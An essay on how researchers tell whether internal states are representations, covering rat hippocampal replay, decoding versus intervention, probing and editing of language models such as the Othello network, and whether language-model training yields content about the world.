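The rat may be working out where to go. In open arenas, replay sequences have predicted a rat's next path. Rats have also replayed a path to an unpleasant place just before avoiding it.

However, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found no reliable relation between replay and the rat's next choice in a spatial memory task. Replay more often represented places where the rat had previously found rewards and places it hadn't visited recently. They concluded that replay helps store and update memories and doesn't directly guide the next choice.

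One experiment makes the apparent evidence of planning harder to interpret. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that for three seconds after a rat stopped, its replays avoided the path it had just taken, and that replays of past experience became more common later. Their preprint, *Self-avoidance dominates the selection of hippocampal replay*, had reported that the early replays mostly followed paths the rat was about to take. A model in which recently active neurons become fatigued produced both the replay sequences and their avoidance of the recent path.

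Fatigue could make replay look like planning. Suppose a rat arrives at a junction by one of four corridors and leaves at random by one of the other three. If replay is equally likely to show any of the four, it will match the rat's next path 25% of the time. If fatigue rules out the corridor the rat has just used, the match rate rises to 33%, even though the rat hasn't planned anything. This doesn't explain every result, but researchers need to compare replay with the match rate that fatigue alone would produce.

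The review *Awake replay* (2025) finds "only marginal evidence" that replay guides decisions as they happen. It suggests instead that replay may let a rat learn from experiences it isn't having, and may mark some memories for strengthening during sleep. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) supports selective learning with a maze task that separated how much reward a rat got from how far the reward differed from what it expected. A model that replayed surprising rewards more often predicted the rats' learning over several days better than models with no replay, random replay or replay biased toward large rewards.

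Replay may sometimes guide choices. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, replays predicted rats' choices only while the rats were updating a memory. During sleep in the same period, replay favored the location of a new, larger reward. The model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* reproduces existing findings without assuming that replay improves behavior, but it is compatible with the possibility that other systems could sometimes use replay to make decisions.

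Rats may not need replay to plan. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* describes another kind of place-cell sequence, which occurs during navigation and points toward the rat's goal. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus.

### Interrupting replay

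Most attempts to disrupt replay have targeted ripples, because equipment can detect a ripple as it begins. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* reports that disrupting ripples while rodents sleep after training interferes with the reactivation of hippocampal cells and markedly impairs spatial memory. Prolonging ripples improves accuracy in memory tasks, according to *Pathological and Physiological Significance of Hippocampal Ripples in Epilepsy*.

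*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* describes one such experiment. Four rats had already learned six paired associations, which normally helps rats learn new ones quickly. After the rats were exposed to new pairs, each ripple during sleep or rest triggered a 0.3-millisecond electrical pulse to fibers in the hippocampal system, which interfered with the fast learning. The sample was small, but the result agrees with the earlier work.

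These experiments make it unlikely that all activity during ripples is a useless by-product. They don't show that the *path* in a replay matters, because the pulse also disrupts any other activity at the time. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) found that replay can occur without ripples. Disrupting ripples may therefore leave some replays intact, and a rat that still chooses well afterwards may have been using those.

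An experiment that Thomson and Piccinini describe provides more specific evidence, although it used artificial reactivation instead of natural replay. Researchers labeled the cells that were active while an animal was in a particular chamber. Later they used light to reactivate those cells while shocking the animal's feet. When they put the animal back in the original chamber, it froze in fear, although it had never been shocked there. So activity connected with an absent place can change what an animal learns about that place. The experiment doesn't show that the order of firing matters, but the result is hard to explain unless the rest of the brain used the cells' activity as a stand-in for the chamber.

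| State | Separate from its object? | Separate from a fixed response? | Separate from the controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's record of the way home | Yes, the nest can be missing | Partly, it guides a run and then a search | Partly, it builds up before the return |
| Prediction of an arm's movement | Yes, it precedes the feedback | Yes, it can correct movements and improve later predictions | Perhaps, if imagery uses the same emulator |
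| Rat's replay | Yes, the rat is elsewhere | Yes, no particular movement has to follow | Yes, it occurs during rest and sleep |

### Has anyone observed a representation?

Thomson and Piccinini argue that neuroscientists no longer need to infer that representations exist, because they routinely observe and manipulate them. For states that describe the world, they require that the state carry information about something outside the system, that similar states correspond systematically to similar things, and that the system use the states to guide behavior.

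They explicitly leave out the representation of space, so replay isn't one of their examples. Their best example of activity without a present stimulus comes from a memory task for monkeys. A spot flashes on a screen, and after a delay of up to 40 seconds the monkey must look where the spot was. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex stay active throughout the delay, and different cells respond most strongly for different locations.

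These cells might have been preparing the eye movement, so researchers trained monkeys to look in the opposite direction from the spot on some trials. The activity of 59% of the cells depended on where the spot had been, while 25% were tuned to the movement. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex made monkeys worse at looking toward remembered spots, but they could still look at visible ones. The activity is separate from its object because the spot has gone. It continues while the monkey waits and can lead to a movement toward or away from where the spot was. It is a better example than replay because researchers know what the monkey needs it for.

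Drayson's *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* rejects the claim that such experiments let us observe representations independently of theory. The objection seems right, at least on Thomson and Piccinini's own definition. They say that a state represents something only if the system has the function of producing that state to carry information about the thing. An electrode records firing, and a lesion shows that the firing matters, but we have to infer the function from many results together. That inference can still be very good, as it is for the monkeys, and scientists are often justified in believing in things they can't observe directly.

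The inference is less secure for replay. A skeptic can say that researchers have found only cells firing again in a familiar order, and that the path they decode from this firing is one the rat never uses. The fatigue model doesn't show that the skeptic is right, because we can know what produces a sequence without knowing whether it has a use. The ripple experiments are evidence that replay has a use, but they leave open whether the rat uses the path itself.

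On a theory like Millikan's, what replay represents would also depend on whether its function is planning or storage. Suppose a rat runs down a corridor, someone blocks the corridor overnight, and the rat replays the run in the morning. The replay is correct if its function is to store a memory of yesterday's run, but mistaken if its function is to give the rest of the brain information about which routes are available. Decoding the path more accurately can't settle which it is, because the path is the same in both cases.

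### Is disengaging from the present where cognition begins?

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, think that flexible behavior isn't enough for cognition, since even bacteria adapt their behavior to their surroundings. They propose that a cognitive agent must be able to detach from the present and consider situations that aren't actual.

This is a stronger requirement than having a state whose object is absent. The ant cannot see its nest, but its record follows the steps it is actually taking, and the monkey remembers a spot that actually appeared. Neither animal has to consider what would happen if things were different. An emulator would meet the requirement if someone used it to compare several movements before making one. Replay would meet it if a rat used sequences to explore routes it had never taken.

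Like the ability to run a model off-line, this may distinguish a particular kind of thinking without being necessary for representation. An ant on stilts searches 5 m too far because its record of the distance is wrong, and that explanation holds whether or not the ant can imagine being somewhere else.

To settle the question in rats, researchers would have to interrupt replay according to its content. Equipment could decode each sequence as it begins and interrupt only those that run down the left arm of a maze, whether or not there is a ripple. In another group, it could interrupt an equal number that run down the right arm. If replay is part of planning, the interruption should change the rat's next choice. If replay stores memories, the next choice might be normal, but the rat should later remember less about the arm whose replays were interrupted. If the path replayed doesn't matter,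 interrupting either arm's replays should have the same effect. To test whether rats can consider possibilities in Corcoran and colleagues' sense, researchers would have to interrupt replays of a route the rat has never taken and see whether this makes the rat worse at using the route when it first opens.

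## Telling a state that is used from one that can only be read out

Researchers can work out a path from the firing of a resting rat's place cells without knowing whether the rat uses that path for anything. This is *decoding*, in which an outside observer records an internal state and predicts some variable from it. To find out whether the state matters to the animal, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the state and measure the effect on behavior. For example, they can scramble a correlation to see whether a system survives less well.

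The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the hunting animal has a second cell that is active exactly when prey is present but connects to nothing. As before, a catch gives the animal 5 units of food, a lunge uses 1, and we count the net food over 200 occasions.

| | How often the cell matches the prey | Net food with both cells working | Net food with this cell silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
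| First cell | 82% | 310 | 0 |
| Second cell | 100% | 310 | 310 |

An animal without the first cell never lunges, whereas silencing the second cell changes nothing. Someone who only decoded the cells' activity would still conclude that the second cell is the animal's prey detector.

### Use and usability in the brain

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". It distinguishes four properties that an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the format is one the system could use, and the system actually uses it. The second cell carries useful information, but the system doesn't use it. Whether the cell's format is usable depends on whether a format counts as usable when no other cell can access it.

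Format matters because information can be present but hard to extract. The signals leaving the eye carry information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain needs many further steps to extract it. Researchers often test for a usable format with a *linear decoder*, which multiplies each cell's activity by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose that prey is present when exactly one of two cells is active. Anyone who knows this rule can detect prey perfectly, but a linear decoder can't. If the total is below the threshold when neither cell is active and above it when either is active alone, it will also be above it when both are active. A more flexible decoder could learn the rule, but it would then be doing some of the extraction itself.

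Some researchers call any state that carries information a representation. Others also require the state to be useful or usable, and still others require that it actually be used. Baker and colleagues don't rank these definitions, because each suits different research. For example, an engineer who wants to control a robotic arm with brain signals needs signals that a computer can read, whether or not the brain uses them. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they thought about representation in a more demanding sense than the one they used in their publications, and nobody reported the reverse.

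The *fusiform face area*, a region of the human visual system, shows how intervention can test what recordings suggest. A decoder can tell from the area's activity whether a person is seeing a face or something else. Baker and colleagues also cite evidence that electrically stimulating the area makes people see something like a face, and that damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities.

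Either result alone would be weaker evidence. Stimulation might work by activating another region that the signal reaches. Damage might remove something that all vision needs, as damage to the eyes would, although this is unlikely if other visual abilities survive. Together, the two results are good evidence that the brain uses activity in this area to see faces.

These results don't show that the face area represents *whose* face it is. Decoders can identify individual faces more readily from activity in another region, the anterior inferotemporal cortex. If that region depends on the face area, damage to the face area could stop someone from recognizing a friend even if the face area itself doesn't represent identity.

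A test that requires actual use, though, would miss states that only become useful later. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorized a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. At first the memory has little effect on how they respond to speakers of the language, but it becomes useful as they learn more.

### Harding's three conditions

Artificial neural networks are easier to test than brains because researchers can record and change every internal state. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a network's state represents some property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun. The state must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

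To test for information, researchers train a *probe*, a decoder that learns from labelled examples, and check its predictions on new ones. If the probe predicts them well, the information is there.

To test whether the network uses the state, researchers change the state so that the probe becomes less certain about the property, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the network's output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the rest of the network reads the state, so Harding requires the change to reduce the certainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the network.

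It is also hard to remove information about one property without disturbing information about others, because one state usually carries information about many properties. Harding's example is a network that fills in the missing verb in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose we remove the information about which nouns are singular, and the network no longer prefers either verb. It may have been using that information, but if we also garbled the information about the sentence's structure, it may instead have failed to identify which noun is the subject. Harding therefore requires further probes to confirm that the information about other properties hasn't changed.

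To test for misrepresentation, we try to correct an error. For example, a network might reject the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If we push its internal state for that word toward *noun* and the network then accepts the sentence, we have good evidence that the misrepresentation caused the wrong answer.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the third condition redundant for beliefs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also rejects it, and objects that Harding makes claims about what a network represents less general by tying representation to a particular task. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers treats possible misrepresentation as something a good theory of content should allow for, not as part of what determines content. That seems right,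 since once we know what a state represents, we also know when it would be wrong.

Chalmers agrees with Harding that information and use are both important. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use work better for abstract concepts but often don't determine a single content.

In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, the evidence comes almost entirely from how the model uses a state. In 2022 Meng and colleagues looked for the part of a language model that makes it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then altered that part so that the model completed the sentence with "Rome" instead. The altered model's advice for seeing the tower was to fly to Rome. Yet it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The change affected more than one sentence, but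 much less than a change in a person's belief would.

### The network that learned Othello

The best-known attempt to combine decoding and intervention uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color.

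In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) says the network has 25 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Nobody told the network the rules or showed it a board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it might have relied on superficial patterns in the lists or kept track of the board.

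Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were right 88% to 98% of the time, and linear ones 76% to 79%. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe might have computed the board state itself.

The researchers therefore also changed the network's internal state so that the probe read a different board. Suppose three squares in a line contain one of the player's discs, then one of the opponent's, and the third is empty. The player can move to the empty square, because this traps the opponent's disc. If we edit the internal board so that the middle disc belongs to the player, there is nothing to trap, and a network that uses this board should stop predicting the move (unless the move traps discs in another direction). In the experiment, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead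 of the real one.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work very well when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or "theirs" and white is about to move. A linear decoder can't apply this rule, which is the same kind as the one about the two cells.

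Later work has changed how much the probes seem to show. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) finds that one can predict the board with about 80% accuracy from a record of who placed each disc and when, without working out which discs had changed color. Garg then measures how much of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy each probe closes.

| What the probe reads | Kind of probe | Baseline accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
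|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 80% | 74% | None |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | Linear | 81% | 99% | 92% |

So the linear probe for black and white, which seemed fairly successful, did worse than a baseline that ignores the main rule of the game. The baseline's more flexible decoder doesn't fully explain this, since a linear decoder gets 76% from the same record. The result for "mine" and "theirs" is much stronger evidence that the network's state reflects changes of color. Garg's method doesn't test whether the network uses that information.

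*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) avoids the worry about probes in another way, by not training them on labelled boards. Across seven families of language model, it reports up to 99% accuracy in matching what the models had learned to positions on the board. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from the probes, but it is still a form of decoding, so the editing experiments remain the best evidence that the network uses its representation of the board.

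### What is training for?

Harding's test for use needs a task at which the network can do better or worse. The researcher can choose one, but on Shea's theory, a system can gain its own task functions by learning from feedback. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, suggest that this could apply to artificial networks, which have no evolutionary history but do learn.

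Landau and Keren are responding to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", a 2024 proposal that the internal states of large networks become more alike because they all approximate the same reality. They object that similarity between two networks doesn't determine what either one's states are about, because each state still correlates with many things. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found in 2026 that larger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that much of the apparent similarity disappeared after correcting for this.

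If training does give internal states functions, we still have to say what those functions are. The Othello network doesn't help much with this, because a list of moves completely determines the board, while text about the world doesn't determine the world in the same way.

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that this training gives a model the function of producing probable text, whether or not it is true. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" has correctly predicted what people are likely to write, even though the answer is false.

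Training can even penalize a model for favoring the correct answer. Suppose that 70% of the passages that name Australia's capital wrongly say Sydney, 30% say Canberra, and the context doesn't indicate which name will follow. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 99% and Sydney 1% has an average surprise of about 4.7 bits. A model that gives Sydney 70% and Canberra 30% has an average surprise of about 0.9 bits, so training will favor the second model.

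Bender and Koller (2020) make a broader argument against worldly content. They imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. They argue that nothing inside the octopus could be about coconuts, because it has never come across one.

One reply is that the relations among a model's states can match relations in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Researchers call this a *structural correspondence*. For example, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models' states for color words are arranged somewhat like the colors themselves. But Williams points out that such matches are easy to find. The slight differences in color between a person's neurons might happen to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to them. The match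 with colors might also be a side effect of how people use color words. If people use the words for similar colors in similar sentences, the model's states may match the colors only because they match the sentences.

Williams therefore sets two requirements. The model's processing must respond to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the world. There is some evidence for the first. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that a model added a particular pattern to its internal state before answering "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital. When they added the same pattern while the model was processing other countries, the model often moved toward the right capital, such as Beijing for China, but the pattern had no effect in 37% of cases.

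To test the second requirement, Williams suggests rearranging a model's states to match either the real world or the statistics of language more closely, and seeing which change helps more. The test works only where the two differ, as they would if "Australia" appeared more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this experiment. They moved a model's state for a city away from the position that matched its real coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't test the rival correspondence with language, and they counted true answers as successes even though they used models trained only to predict text.

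A model whose function is to predict text can still have states that track the world, just as a frog that needs food can have a state that tracks movement. A model that has to predict both atlases and careless travel blogs might do best by keeping track of Australia's real capital and, separately, of how likely each writer is to get it wrong. Part of its state could then be about Canberra even when it correctly predicts that a blogger will write "Sydney". Williams accepts that a model could work this way, but researchers would have to show that a particular model does.

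Many models also go through a second stage of training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to give the kinds they prefer. Williams argues that this training selects answers partly because they are true, so it can give a model the function of being right about the world.

A skeptic could reply that training selects answers people *think* are true. If the people comparing answers hadn't heard about Kraków, they would go on rewarding "Warsaw". The truth affects the model through their approval, much as the prey affects the hunting animal's cell through the shadow. Williams could answer that approval matched the truth often enough for truth to explain why training kept many of the answers. That is plausible for capital cities but less so for claims people can't easily check.

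Chalmers calls it "tricky" to say whether language models' attitudes are about words or the world, but thinks the models can at least represent some of the world's structure. They may also inherit meanings from the language they use. The octopus would then get its connection to coconuts from the islanders, who have seen them.

### The limits of intervention

An artificial change can push a system into states it never normally enters. *MetaOthello* (2026) edits a network's representation of the board by adding a pattern taken from a probe, multiplied by five, at all eight layers. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this may be too strong. If a state normally varies between −1 and 1 in some direction and we push it to 5, parts of the network that don't respond to that direction during a game may start to do so.

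A weak change can be misleading too. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), editing a single layer of the Othello network had some effect, but editing several worked better. The paper attributes this to many layers building up the board and using it at the same time. Similarly, if either of two cells could make the hunting animal lunge, silencing one would change nothing, and we might wrongly conclude that the animal doesn't use that cell.

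Interventions in brains usually affect whole regions, which makes them harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that a stroke could change how a frog catches prey for reasons unrelated to what its states represent. Stimulation that made the frog snap at a particular place, as if a worm were there, would be more convincing. The Othello experiments have this advantage, because the edited network predicted moves that suited a particular different board, rather than just making more mistakes.

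The choice of task can also change the result. If we alter a language model so that it says "Canberra" more often, it may answer geography questions better but predict text worse. Harding lets the researcher choose the task, whereas Williams thinks the model's training should determine what counts as success.

Even a precise intervention may not settle which of several correlated variables a state is about. If we activate the cell in the hunting animal and the animal lunges, we learn that the cell controls lunging, but the cell could still represent prey, a shadow, or anything that is either prey or a leaf. Researchers can sometimes separate such variables by changing the surroundings instead of the state, as Ewert did by showing toads cardboard shapes that looked like prey but weren't food. They can't separate an Othello position from the set of all move sequences that lead to it, because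 in a legal game the position occurs exactly when one of those sequences has been played.
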